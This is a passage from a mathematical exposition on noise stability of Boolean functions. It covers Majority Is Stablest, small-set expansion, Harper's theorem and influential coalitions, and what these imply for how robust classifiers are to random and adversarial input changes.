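De and colleagues use a function J(a, b), which extends the Λ defined earlier for lopsided functions to two different shares. It is the probability that one Gaussian falls below the level for a and the other below the level for b. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", J(f(x), f(y)) is 1 when both answers are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that an input and its noisy copy both receive "yes". De and colleagues show that for low-influence functions this average exceeds J(μ, μ) by at most a small error, where μ is the share of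 "yes" answers. When μ = 1/2, J(μ, μ) is majority's limit. The proof uses induction to reduce an inequality about n bits to one about functions of a single bit, a technique O'Donnell highlights in his survey. The technique also gives an elementary proof of Borell's theorem. It does not lower the required dimension, however, because the error again shrinks only logarithmically in the influences.

*Noise stability on the Boolean hypercube via a renormalized Brownian motion* (Eldan, Mikulincer and Raghavendra, 2022) improved the rate. The proof follows a point that starts at the centre of the cube. Each coordinate moves at random, slowing down as it nears +1 or −1, and the point eventually settles in a uniformly random corner. At every moment, the value of the function's polynomial at the point is the probability that the final corner will be a "yes". For a balanced function, this probability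 starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1.

The average square of that probability at time log(1/(1 − ρ)) determines the noise stability at ρ. For a flip rate of 1%, this time is about 3.9. A function is stable if the probability has come close to 0 or 1 by then. At the start, the dictator's probability gains variance at a rate of 1/4. For a function with low influences, the rate is at most about 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16, the rate for a Gaussian half-space. A form of hypercontractivity for this random motion shows that the influences rarely become large along the way, so the bound on the rate continues to hold.

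For functions with values 0 and 1, the resulting error is

(C/(1 − √ρ)) · τ^((1 − ρ)/27).

At a fixed noise level, a power of τ eventually shrinks far faster than 1/log(1/τ). But at a flip rate of 1%, the exponent is only 0.0007 and the factor in front is about 99. For a majority vote on 150,528 bits, the power of τ equals 0.995, so the error is about 99C. The bound improves on the elementary one only if the error is below about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, which would require C to be less than about 0.0003. Eldan and colleagues do not give the value of C. Stronger noise helps only a little. At a flip rate of 25%, C would still have to be below about 0.014.

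### What one can prove for these sizes

The proofs don't rule out a low-influence function that beats majority by a wide margin at the dimension of an image, though nothing here suggests that one exists. Much better estimates exist for particular kinds of function.

Balanced weighted votes are the clearest case, with an error of at most a constant times the largest weight divided by √(1 − ρ²). Lecture notes from Boston University also give this bound. For equal weights and a flip rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.09 with 3,072 bits and 0.013 with 150,528, so majority's 6.4% is a good estimate for such votes at image size.

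For arbitrary balanced functions with low influences, a cruder argument gives a modest improvement on the elementary floor. Let ℓ(x) = Σ f̂({i}) · xᵢ be the part of the polynomial with one bit per term, and let W be the sum of its squared coefficients. Because f is always ±1,

W = average of f · ℓ ≤ average of |ℓ|.

If no coefficient dominates, the average of |ℓ| is close to √(2/π) · √W by the central limit theorem, so W is at most about 2/π, or 0.64, with an error of roughly the size of the largest influence. The rest of the squared weight is on sets of at least two bits, so the noise stability is at most Wρ + (1 − W)ρ². At a flip rate of 1%, the disagreement rate is therefore at least 1.3% for both image sizes, compared with 1% from the elementary bound and 6.4% from majority's limit. Khot and co-authors gave a bound of this kind in their original Max-Cut work, and De and colleagues call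 it the "2/π" theorem.

Mossel and colleagues construct functions with small influences that depend only on the vote total, yet have more squared weight than majority on sets of up to three bits. We therefore can't close the gap by treating pairs of bits next, then triples, and showing that majority always has the most weight on small sets.

### What nearly optimal functions look like

Borell's theorem does not establish whether half-spaces are the only optimal sets. Mossel and Neeman show that they are, and that any nearly optimal set is close to a half-space. They use the invariance principle to extend this result to functions of bits. If a function has low enough influences and its stability is within δ of the Gaussian optimum, then some weighted vote differs from it by at most C(ρ) · δ^c on average. They show that a positive exponent c exists but do not determine its value.

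In October 2026, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues found the best exponent, 1/2, in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*. They bound the distance to the nearest weighted vote by C√δ + h(τ), where δ is now the shortfall in the disagreement rate and h(τ) goes to zero with the influences. They devised the proof strategy and used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to help write out the technical details. Their theorem is for negative correlations because in Max-Cut the aim is for the two answers to differ as often as possible. For functions whose answer reverses when every bit reverses, such as majority, this is equivalent to making the answers agree as often as possible at the corresponding positive correlation.

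A small change to majority shows why no larger exponent is possible. If we reverse its answer on all strings whose vote total is within a√n of a tie, for some small number a, this affects a share of strings proportional to a but lowers the score by only about a². The distance from a weighted vote is therefore of the order of the square root of the shortfall.

Buhai and colleagues use the theorem to limit how far any efficient method can improve on the Goemans–Williamson guarantee when each node has a bounded number of links. They assume the Unique Games Conjecture, but note that OpenAI has posted a proof of it. If that proof is correct, the limit depends only on a standard assumption about the hardness of NP problems.

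For classifiers, the robust theorem means that a function of many random bits, none of them influential, can come close to the stability limit only if it is nearly linear. For bits, the theorem again describes the limit of small influences, since neither C nor h(τ) has a published value. Mossel and Neeman's version for Gaussian space has no influence condition, and its constants depend only on the noise level, so it applies to an image of any size.

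## A classifier that errs on one input in a hundred

The error region of an accurate classifier is far from balanced. Let E be this region, α the share of inputs in it, and f the function that equals 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. When α = 0.01, how often does noise move an input into or out of E?

The lopsided version of Majority Is Stablest applies to such functions but gives little information about them. It bounds the probability that an input and its noisy copy both lie in E, up to an added error term. That probability is at most 0.01 anyway, so an error term of 0.01 makes the bound trivial. The influence condition doesn't help either, because every small region has small influences. Flipping a bit changes f only if the string lies in E before or after the flip, so no influence exceeds 2α. A useful bound needs to shrink with α and hold for every region, and hypercontractivity provides one.

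### Small-set expansion

Let x be a uniformly random string and y its noisy copy, with correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The small-set expansion theorem, which O'Donnell traces to work by Ahlswede and Gács in 1976, states that

P(x and y both in E) ≤ α^(2/(1+ρ)).

Dividing by α gives the probability that a noisy copy of a misclassified input is still misclassified:

P(y in E, given x in E) ≤ α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) = α^(ε/(1−ε)).

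The proof needs only the Bonami–Beckner inequality and Hölder's inequality. Write T for smoothing with correlation √ρ. Smoothing twice with √ρ is the same as smoothing once with ρ, so the probability that x and y both lie in E is the average of f · T(Tf), which equals ‖Tf‖₂². Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by ‖f‖_p · ‖T(Tf)‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Take p = 1 + ρ, which makes q = 1 + 1/ρ. For this q, Bonami–Beckner allows smoothing with any correlation up to 1/√(q − 1), which is exactly √ρ, so ‖T(Tf)‖_q ≤ ‖Tf‖₂. Together,

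‖Tf‖₂² ≤ ‖f‖_p · ‖Tf‖₂, and therefore ‖Tf‖₂ ≤ ‖f‖_p = α^(1/(1+ρ)).

Squaring both sides gives the theorem. The last equality holds because f is 0 or 1, so the average of f^p is just α.

The table gives the resulting upper limits on how often a noisy copy of a misclassified input stays misclassified:

| Error rate α | 1% of bits flipped (ρ = 0.98) | 5% (ρ = 0.9) | 10% (ρ = 0.8) | 25% (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
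| 10% | 0.977 | 0.886 | 0.774 | 0.464 |
| 1% | 0.955 | 0.785 | 0.599 | 0.215 |
| 0.01% | 0.911 | 0.616 | 0.359 | 0.046 |

For a classifier with 1% error, the hypercontractive bound guarantees that a 5% flip rate moves at least 21.5% of the misclassified inputs out of the error region. The elementary lower bound of 4εα(1 − α) on the disagreement rate, which holds for all functions, guarantees only 9.9%. As α goes to 0, the hypercontractive figure approaches 100%, while the elementary one never exceeds 2ε, or 10%.

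In Fourier terms, only a small share of a small region's squared weight can be on single bits. O'Donnell's sharp version of this fact limits that weight to 2α² ln(1/α), which is about 9% of the total for α = 0.01. For majority, the share is about 64%. Most of a small region's weight is therefore on products of two or more bits, which noise damps more strongly.

Two examples show how close actual regions come to the limit. Suppose the classifier errs exactly when seven particular bits are all −1, so that α = 1/128. A noisy copy stays in the region if none of the seven bits flips, which happens 70% of the time at a 5% flip rate. The limit for a region of this size is 77%. If the classifier instead errs on the 1% of strings with the highest vote totals, then when there are many bits, 54% of noisy copies stay in the region at a 5% flip rate and 13% at a 25% flip rate.

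The seven-bit region is smaller than the vote-total region, but a larger fraction of its inputs stay inside it after noise. This doesn't contradict Majority Is Stablest, which compares regions of equal size. At a 5% flip rate, a vote-total region containing 1/128 of all inputs keeps about 53% of its noisy copies. The probability that an input and its noisy copy both lie in the region is then about 0.0041, compared with 0.0055 for the seven-bit region, and the theorem's error term allows a difference that small.

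For vanishingly small regions the order reverses, and O'Donnell shows that the vote-total region has essentially the exponent in the theorem. If a scaled vote total exceeds a high level t, it usually exceeds it only slightly. Noise shrinks the total to about ρt and adds a Gaussian of variance 1 − ρ². The new total exceeds t only if that Gaussian exceeds about t·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) standard deviations, which has probability close to α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), apart from factors that grow like powers of log(1/α).

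### Does it help to ask again?

A possible repair for an answer that looks wrong is to flip a few of the input's bits at random and run the classifier again. For a misclassified input, the theorem guarantees that at 1% error and a 5% flip rate, the classifier is right about the new string at least 21.5% of the time.

But the classifier is right about the new string, whose true label may differ from the original's. If the true rule is balanced, noise at this rate changes the true label of at least 5% of inputs, and of 14.4% if the rule is majority. Both figures are much larger than the classifier's 1% error rate.

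Retrying every input with noise also doesn't reduce errors on average. A noisy copy of a uniformly random string is uniformly random, so the classifier errs on 1% of the copies too. Among a million inputs, it makes about 10,000 errors. Noise at a 5% flip rate moves at least 2,150 of those inputs out of the error region and moves the same number of correctly classified inputs into it. A single retry is useful only when there is some independent reason to distrust the first answer.

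Many retries do better. Let m(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that fall in E. At a flip rate of 25%, Bonami–Beckner with q = 5 bounds the average of m⁵ by α^(5/2), or 0.00001. Wherever m is at least 1/2, m⁵ is at least 1/32, so this happens on at most 0.032% of inputs. On the rest, the classifier is right about most noisy copies. But here too, the noise can change the true label. At this flip rate, majority changes its own answer on a third of inputs, so being right about most copies does not guarantee recovering the original label.

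All of this assumes uniformly random bits and can fail for other distributions. For example, if 1% of the inputs form a cluster far from all the others and a classifier errs on the whole cluster, weak noise leaves practically all the inputs in that cluster misclassified, whatever the exponent in the theorem.

Independent coordinates with more than two values are less of a problem, though they weaken the bound. O'Donnell gives a version for coordinates whose possible values each have probability at least λ, where noise redraws each coordinate with probability 1 − ρ. For 256 equally likely brightness levels, 1% error and ρ = 0.5, the upper bound on the probability that a misclassified input stays misclassified rises from 0.215 to about 0.565. As λ goes to 0, the bound approaches 1 and becomes trivial.

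### Reaching a small region from outside

An adversary usually starts from an input that the classifier gets right, so the chance of entering E matters more than the chance of leaving it. The relevant tool is reverse hypercontractivity, which Christer Borell proved in 1982. Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues applied it to sets of bit strings in *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality*.

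The ordinary inequality says that smoothing flattens a function's peaks. The reverse one says that smoothing fills in its gaps. It concerns functions that are never negative, and it uses ‖f‖_p with p below 1, which gives more weight to small values. In one convenient form, for f and g that are never negative,

average of f(x)·g(y) ≥ ‖f‖_p · ‖g‖_p, with p = 1 − ρ.

Let f and g mark two sets S and T, each containing a share β of all strings. Each norm is then β^(1/(1−ρ)), and dividing the product by β gives

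P(y in T, given x in S) ≥ β^((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) = β^((1−ε)/ε).

The exponent is the reciprocal of the one in small-set expansion. The bound doesn't depend on the number of bits or on where the two sets lie. Mossel and colleagues give the example of two sets that each contain a third of all strings. If noise flips each bit with probability 0.3, a random member of the first set lands in the second with probability at least (1/3)^(0.7/0.3), about 7.7%.

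For sets of different sizes, let S have share β and T have share β^a. The bound becomes

P(y in T, given x in S) ≥ β^((√a + ρ)²/(1−ρ²)).

If S is any half of the inputs and T is the 1% that the classifier gets wrong, then at a flip rate of 25%, adding noise to a random input from S produces an error with probability at least 0.016%. In the least favourable arrangement that Mossel and colleagues analyse, the two sets are at opposite ends of the cube, for example with S as the half with the lower vote totals and T as the 1% with the highest. The true probability is then about 0.13%, so the bound is within a factor of about eight. At a flip rate of 5%, however, the bound falls to about 7 × 10⁻²⁰.

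Mossel and colleagues developed these bounds for a problem similar to retrying, in which several players receive separate noisy copies of one random string and try to produce the same bit without communicating. Their result implies that if a set contains at most half of all strings, the probability that k noisy copies of a random input all land in it is at most about k^(−ν), where ν = 1/ρ² − 1. At a flip rate of 5%, ν is only 0.23, so ten times as many copies may lower the probability by a factor of less than two. Majority attains this slow rate, so large regions can't be ruled out as quickly as they could be with independent trials.

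### From a noisy error to a nearby one

If noise can turn an input into an error, an adversary could have chosen the same error. This doesn't tell us how far the error is from the original input.

At a flip rate of 5%, noise flips about 500 bits of a 10,000-bit string x, and it flips more than 551 only 1% of the time. If slightly more than 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least one of those errors must lie within 551 flips of x. If slightly more than 99% are errors, the same reasoning only guarantees an error within about 449 flips, because noise flips at least 449 bits about 99% of the time. Raising the error rate in noise from 1% to 99% therefore shortens the guaranteed distance by only about 100 flips.

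For a single input x, no better bound is possible. A classifier could be right on every string within 448 flips of x and wrong on all others. But most strings differ from x in about 5,000 places, so this classifier would be wrong almost everywhere. A proof that errors lie closer has to use the classifier's accuracy and has to be about typical inputs.

Suppose that at least half of all inputs have no error within d flips, and let S be a set of such inputs that makes up exactly half of all inputs. By reverse hypercontractivity, noise applied to a random input from S produces an input in the error set E with at least some guaranteed probability h. Reaching E from S requires flipping more than d bits. If d is so large that noise flips more than d bits with probability below h, the supposition is false, and more than half of all inputs have an error within d flips.

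For 10,000 bits and 1% error, a standard bound on the number of flips gives these distances:

| Flip rate | Average number of flips | Guaranteed probability h | More than half of inputs have an error within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2,700 flips |
| 5% | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 720 flips |
| 0.75% | 75 | about 10⁻¹²⁸ | about 370 flips |

At any fixed flip rate, the guaranteed distance grows like εn, so it stays a constant fraction of the number of bits n. The bound improves if the flip rate shrinks as n grows. The best rate is about 0.75/√n, which gives a distance of about 3.7√n. The probability h is then far too small for anyone to find such an error by sampling noise, but the proof only requires h to be positive.

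Even this is about three times the distance that a direct geometric argument gives. Diochnos and colleagues use Harper's isoperimetric theorem to show that, for half of all inputs, about 1.17√n chosen bit flips are enough to reach an input the classifier gets wrong. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips.

Random noise is much less effective than an adversary at reaching the region of high vote totals. With 10,000 bits, the top 1% of strings have totals above about 233. An adversary who starts from a tied vote can get there with 117 flips, since each change from −1 to +1 raises the total by 2. Noise at a 5% rate makes about 500 flips from the same starting point, but roughly half of them lower the total. The total typically ends up only about 44 from where it started, and it passes 233 about once in 20 million attempts.

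Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value also moves an image much farther than the distance to the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that if a classifier errs on at least 1% of the noisy versions of an image, the median distance from those versions to the nearest error is at most 2.33σ. The noise itself moves an image of 3,072 values by about 55σ.

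## The same functions when an adversary chooses the flips

Among balanced functions, the dictator is the most stable under random flips, and at low flip rates majority changes its answer many times as often as the dictator does. The order reverses when an adversary sees the input and chooses which bits to flip. Flipping the one bit that the dictator copies changes its answer on every input. To change majority's answer, the adversary must overcome the winning margin, and each flip reduces that margin by only 2.

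The margin among n random votes is about √n times the absolute value of a standard Gaussian. The median of that absolute value is 0.674, so the median input has a margin of about 0.674√n, and changing its majority takes about half that many flips, or 0.34√n. With 10,001 bits (odd, to avoid ties), 34 chosen flips, or 0.34% of the bits, are enough to change the answer on half of all inputs. Flipping each bit at random with probability 0.34% also flips 34 bits on average, but those flips mostly cancel out and change only 3.7% of majority's answers.

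Share of answers that change, for 10,001 bits (in the random columns, the number of flips is an average):

| Bits flipped | Dictator, random | Dictator, chosen | Majority, random | Majority, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 2.0% | 16% |
| 34 | 0.34% | 100% | 3.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 6.4% | 95% |

Being sensitive to noise is no protection in itself. Parity does badly on both tests, since any single flip reverses it.

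### Why the order reverses

A pair of strings that differ in exactly one bit is split if the function gives the two strings different answers. Very weak noise rarely flips more than one bit, and the bit it flips is random, so the chance that it changes the answer depends on the number of split pairs. A balanced function splits at least 1/n of these pairs, and O'Donnell notes that dictators attain this minimum.

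An adversary with one flip can change the answer at any input that belongs to at least one split pair. For the dictator, every input belongs to exactly one, so the adversary always succeeds. Majority on 10,001 bits has about 80 times as many split pairs, but they are all among the 1.6% of inputs where the margin is a single vote. Each of those inputs belongs to 5,001 split pairs, and at the other 98.4% of inputs no single flip changes the answer.

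### Harper's theorem

Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that no set of the same size can do better than this concentration. For a set A of strings, let A_r be the set of all strings within r flips of A. By Harper's theorem, among all sets A of a given size, A_r is smallest when A is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some number of flips of a fixed centre. If no ball has exactly the right size, a ball plus part of the next layer is best. The ball around the all-minus-ones string contains the strings with the lowest vote totals.

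Proving this for one flip is enough. If A and its neighbours together form a set at least as large as the next ball, the same bound applies to that larger set, and we can repeat the step r times. Diochnos and colleagues use this induction, starting from a sharper one-flip bound that Nigmatullin proved in 1967.

Let Y and N be the "yes" and "no" inputs of a balanced function. With r flips, an adversary can change the answer on exactly the "yes" inputs in N_r and the "no" inputs in Y_r. Harper's theorem gives a lower bound on the size of each group. For odd n, majority attains both bounds, because its "yes" inputs form a ball around the all-plus-ones string and its "no" inputs form a ball around the all-minus-ones string.

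So for every budget of r flips, no balanced function has fewer inputs on which an adversary can change the answer than majority does. An adversary who can flip up to 34 bits can change the prediction of any balanced classifier of 10,001 random bits on at least half of all inputs. Among balanced functions, majority also requires the most flips on average to change its answer, about 40 for 10,001 bits.

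Unlike Majority Is Stablest, this result holds for every odd n with no error term. It also needs no condition on influences to exclude the dictator, because the dictator is already among the worst functions against chosen flips.

### From one error in a hundred to nearly every input

A changed prediction may be correct, so to find actual mistakes we apply Harper's theorem to the error region. Suppose it contains a share α of all inputs, and let z be the level that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability α. A Hamming ball of this size consists of the strings with vote totals above about z√n. An adversary with r flips can reach it from any total above z√n − 2r. For large n, the share of inputs within r flips of an error is therefore at least

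Φ(2r/√n − z),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t.

For a 1% error rate, z is 2.33, which gives the earlier figure of 1.17√n flips (117 with 10,000 bits) to make the classifier misclassify half of all inputs. Diochnos and colleagues also show that about 2.34√n flips raise the error rate to 99%. Their direct calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits give the same factors. They also prove bounds that hold at every n, with slightly larger factors of 1.52 and 3.04.

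Greater accuracy helps little. For half of all inputs, the adversary needs at most about 1.86√n flips to reach an error when the error rate is 0.01%, and at most about 2.38√n when it is one in a million. With 10,000 bits, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this limit from 117 flips to 238.

These are genuine mistakes, but the flips may also change the input's true label. If the true rule is balanced, Harper's theorem applies to it too, so 117 chosen flips can change the true label on at least 98% of inputs. The bound therefore doesn't show that an adversary can cause a mistake without changing the true label.

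Many error regions are also much easier to reach than a Hamming ball. In the earlier example of a classifier that errs when seven particular bits are all −1, an adversary needs 3.5 flips on average, however long the string is. A vote-total region of the same size is about 121 flips from the median input when n is 10,000. But random flips at a rate of 5% carry fewer correctly classified inputs into the seven-bit region, 0.24% compared with 0.37% for the vote-total region. So the reversal between dictator and majority also occurs with small error regions.

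### Conjunctions learned from examples

A simple algorithm can learn rules with error regions like this. Diochnos and colleagues tested two algorithms on conjunctions over 100 random bits, the "all of these bits must be on" rules used earlier to show how much the definitions of a successful attack differ. One algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that lists all 100 bits and removes any bit that is off in a "yes" example. When the true rule lists 20 bits or more, "yes" examples are so rare that a training set of 7,232 examples almost always contains none, so the learned rule still lists all 100 bits.

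For a true rule of 20 bits, this learned rule is wrong on about one input in a million. As in the earlier example, changing its prediction takes about 50 flips, while causing a mistake takes far fewer, here about 10. Harper's theorem allows an error region of this size to be about 24 flips from the median input.

The other algorithm swaps bits in and out of a rule that never lists more than 8 of them. For the same long targets, the answer is nearly the same under all three definitions of attack, at about 4 flips.

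Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that the number of training examples needed to learn conjunctions robustly grows at least exponentially with the adversary's budget, even for uniformly random bits. Robust learning here means that the learned rule agrees with the true rule on every input the adversary can reach within the budget. The FIND-S experiment suggests why so many examples are needed. A learner can't tell one long conjunction from another using a sample with no "yes" examples, yet an adversary can easily reach the inputs on which they differ. If the budget is at most of order log n, polynomially many examples in n are enough.

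### An adversary who controls a fixed set of bits

A weaker adversary controls the same set of bits for every input and sets them after seeing all the others. Ben-Or and Linial introduced this problem in 1985 to study how a group can agree on a random bit when some members cheat. O'Donnell describes it as an election in which one candidate has bribed a coalition of voters.

Under majority rule with n voters, a coalition of k who all vote +1 wins with probability about Φ(k/√n). With 10,000 voters, a coalition of 34 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 63%, and a coalition of about 230 raises it to 99%. An adversary who sees the votes before choosing which to flip would need only half as many, because about half of a fixed coalition would have voted +1 anyway.

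In 1988, Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that every balanced function has a bit with influence of at least a constant times log n/n. The elementary bound is only 1/n. Their proof is an application of hypercontractivity. For each bit i, the inputs on which flipping it changes the answer make up a share Inf_i of all inputs. Small-set expansion at ρ = 1/3 limits how much of the bit's effect can survive noise to Inf_i^(3/2). Writing I for the sum of all influences and m for the largest, O'Donnell obtains

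3 · 3^(−I) ≤ Σ Inf_i^(3/2) ≤ √m · I.

The left-hand inequality holds because noise can wipe out the effects of all the bits only if the function's squared weight is mostly on large sets, which makes I large. If I is at least 0.1 log₂ n, the average influence is at least of order log n/n. If I is smaller, the inequality implies that m is at least about n^(−0.32), which is far larger than log n/n.

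This result gives a greedy way to build a coalition when f is monotone, meaning that changing a bit from −1 to +1 never changes the answer from +1 to −1. Fixing the most influential bit at +1 raises the average of f by that bit's influence. Repeating this with the most influential bit of the remaining function makes the answer +1 on 99% of inputs after on the order of n/log n steps. Fixing bits at −1 instead gives a coalition for the answer −1. Functions that are not monotone also have such coalitions, because one can rearrange any function into a monotone one without increasing any coalition's power.

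The fraction of bits the controlling coalition needs therefore shrinks to zero as n grows, but slowly. With the best known constant, given by O'Donnell, the largest influence in a balanced function is at least about (ln n)/(2n). If we ignore a correction that disappears for large n, the greedy method needs up to about 40% of 10,000 bits to force an answer 99% of the time, while 2.3% is enough for majority.

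The method only requires that "yes" isn't too rare, so it also works for an error region containing 1% of inputs. Some coalition of order n/log n bits can therefore force a mistake on 99% of inputs. The method can fail when errors are extremely rare. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014) constructs functions whose "yes" answers are so rare that every coalition of slightly less than half the bits has almost no chance of forcing one.

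### A function that resists coalitions

Majority is optimal against chosen flips but far from optimal against fixed coalitions. A coalition of a few times √n bits controls majority, but Ajtai and Linial showed in 1993 that some nearly balanced functions resist every coalition of up to a constant times n/log² n bits.

Their construction builds on the Tribes function, which divides the bits into groups called tribes, each of roughly log n bits, and answers "yes" if at least one tribe is all +1. Every bit has influence of order (log n)/n, the lowest that the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial allows. But a coalition that controls every bit in one tribe can force a "yes".

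Ajtai and Linial therefore divide the bits into tribes in many different ways, and their function outputs "yes" only if every division contains a unanimous tribe. They choose the tribe size so that any one division almost always contains a unanimous tribe, but all the divisions do at once about half the time. Controlling one tribe no longer helps much, because the other divisions scatter its members among different tribes. A coalition of εn/log² n bits changes the average answer by at most a constant times ε.

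Ajtai and Linial chose the divisions at random and proved only that suitable ones exist. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015) gives an efficient construction. Ivanov and Viola simplified it and brought it much closer to balance in *Resilient functions* (2024). Nobody has closed the gap between n/log² n and n/log n, which Ivanov and Viola call a long-standing open problem.

This resistance disappears if the adversary can choose the bits after seeing the input. On a typical "yes" input, any one division has on the order of log n unanimous tribes. Flipping one bit in each of them leaves that division without a unanimous tribe and changes the answer to "no". For large n, this takes far fewer flips than the 0.34√n that majority withstands on its median input.

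### How far this applies to a patch on an image

An attacker who places a sticker in one corner of a photograph controls a fixed set of coordinates, as a coalition does. But the coalition theorems don't imply that a small patch can always fool a classifier, because the two cases differ in several ways.

The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial guarantees that some coalition works, but its members may be scattered over the whole input, whereas a patch is a block of adjacent pixels. A patch has no effect on a dictator unless it covers the one coordinate that determines the output. The coalition can also be much larger than a patch. The greedy method needs up to about a third of 150,528 bits, the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, while a 50 by 50 pixel patch covers 5%.

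For functions with low influences, the location of the adversary's bits matters less. Mossel and colleagues proved a conjecture known as "It Ain't Over Till It's Over", which applies to balanced functions whose influences are below some threshold, a condition Majority Is Stablest also requires. If we reveal a random 99% of the bits, or any other fixed proportion below 100%, the answer is still undecided on almost all inputs, so whoever controls the remaining bits can choose either answer. The result covers random coalitions, not solid blocks.

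Pixels also have many possible values, which weakens the coalition theorem. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) describes a function of n coordinates, each with n equally likely values including 0, that outputs "yes" exactly when no coordinate is 0. Setting any one coordinate to 0 forces a "no". But with n = 10,000, controlling a coalition of 100 coordinates raises the chance of a "yes" only from 36.8% to 37.2%, because the other 9,900 must still be nonzero.

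Ehud Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two answers. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026 with coalitions of order n/√(log n), however many values each coordinate has. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, then published a shorter proof that ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote after two suggestions from him. This proof lowers the coalition size to order n/log n for any fixed probability of failure.

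For a balanced classifier with independent pixel values, this means that an adversary who controls some small set of pixels can force one of the two labels on almost every image. The result gives no information about the error region of an accurate classifier, because the outcome the adversary can force may be "no error". A classifier with 99% accuracy already makes no error on 99% of images when no pixels are changed.

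Timing also matters, because the coalition in these theorems sets its values after seeing the rest of the input, while an attacker has to print a sticker in advance. This makes no difference for monotone functions, since the best choice is always to set every controlled coordinate to the same extreme. For parity, though, someone who controls one bit can decide the answer after seeing the other bits, but can't change the odds if they have to commit beforehand.

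## Do trained networks and their inputs meet the theorem's conditions?

The Majority Is Stablest theorem assumes that the input bits are independent, that the two answers are about equally common, and that no single bit has much influence. Its noise also leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

Balance is the easiest condition to drop, since a version of the theorem covers classifiers that give one answer more often than the other. The condition that noisy inputs have the same distribution as clean ones usually fails in practice. Adding Gaussian noise to photographs gives grainy pictures that few cameras would produce, and swapping words at random turns sentences into nonsense. A classifier can then make far more errors on noisy inputs than on clean ones, which is impossible with uniform bits because they stay uniform after random flips.

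The theorem requires the input coordinates to be independent, and in almost all real data they are not. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and the words in a sentence depend on each other.

### Well-separated data

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is 1,000 copies of the label, each flipped independently with probability 10%. The classifier takes a majority vote of these bits. On a typical input, about 900 bits agree with the label, so the winning margin is about 800.

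Flipping another 1% of the bits at random lowers that margin by about 16, and the chance that the answer changes is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. An adversary needs about 400 flips to change it. If the bits are uniform, the same random noise changes the answer with probability 6.4%, and an adversary needs about 11 flips for the median input.

The two answers are balanced here, and each bit has almost no influence because a single flip almost never decides the vote. But the bits aren't independent, since any two agree 82% of the time. The noise also changes the distribution slightly, raising the share of wrong bits from 10% to 10.8%. This change doesn't explain the stability, because majority would be just as stable if the noise instead redrew 2% of the bits with the original error rate, which would preserve the distribution exactly.

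This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over uniformly random strings. Such a string is this lopsided with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁰, so the average doesn't measure how majority behaves on these data.

Separated data don't protect every classifier. A dictator classifies 90% of these inputs correctly, and the same noise changes its output on only 1% of them, but an adversary can change its output by flipping one chosen coordinate. Majority is now more robust than the dictator to random noise as well as to chosen flips. Parity's output still changes half the time under this noise.

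Majority is safe partly because it makes almost no errors. The bits are independent given the label, so concentration results like Harper's apply to the inputs with that label. If another classifier errs on 1% of the inputs labelled +1, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard concentration bound, implies that at least half of the inputs with that label are within about 67 bit flips of an error.

### Networks with random weights

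Whether each input coordinate has low influence depends on the classifier as well as the data. Most of the rigorous results for neural networks concern random weights, which networks have before training.

In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) ask whether networks are noise stable or noise sensitive when every value is +1 or −1 and each neuron outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. In a noise-stable family of functions, such as majority, the disagreement rate goes to zero with the flip rate, however many bits there are. In a noise-sensitive family, such as parity, the outputs on an input and its noisy copy become uncorrelated as the number of bits n grows, at any fixed flip rate.

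In a fully connected network, every neuron sees the whole previous layer. Suppose each layer has n neurons with independent Gaussian weights, and two inputs differ in a share v of their bits. Each neuron in the next layer then gives them different values with probability

(2/π) arctan √(v/(1−v)) = arccos(1 − 2v)/π,

which is majority's disagreement rate at flip rate v. In a wide layer, the share of neurons that differ is close to this probability, so we can apply the formula again for each further layer. Starting from two inputs that differ in 1% of their bits:

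| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that differ | 6.4% | 16.3% | 26.4% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 48.9% |

Jonasson and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows without limit as n grows, the network is almost certainly noise sensitive. If the depth stays bounded and the final output rule is itself stable, the network is noise stable. But this stability can be weak, because each layer turns the fraction of differing bits into roughly its square root. With four layers, flipping one bit in a million changes about 18% of the answers, provided the input has many millions of bits.

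The result for deep networks needs no assumption about the data. A random first layer scrambles any two inputs that are neither identical nor exact opposites, so the result holds equally for handwritten digits and for the separated data above. An untrained deep network lacks the stability that majority has on the separated data.

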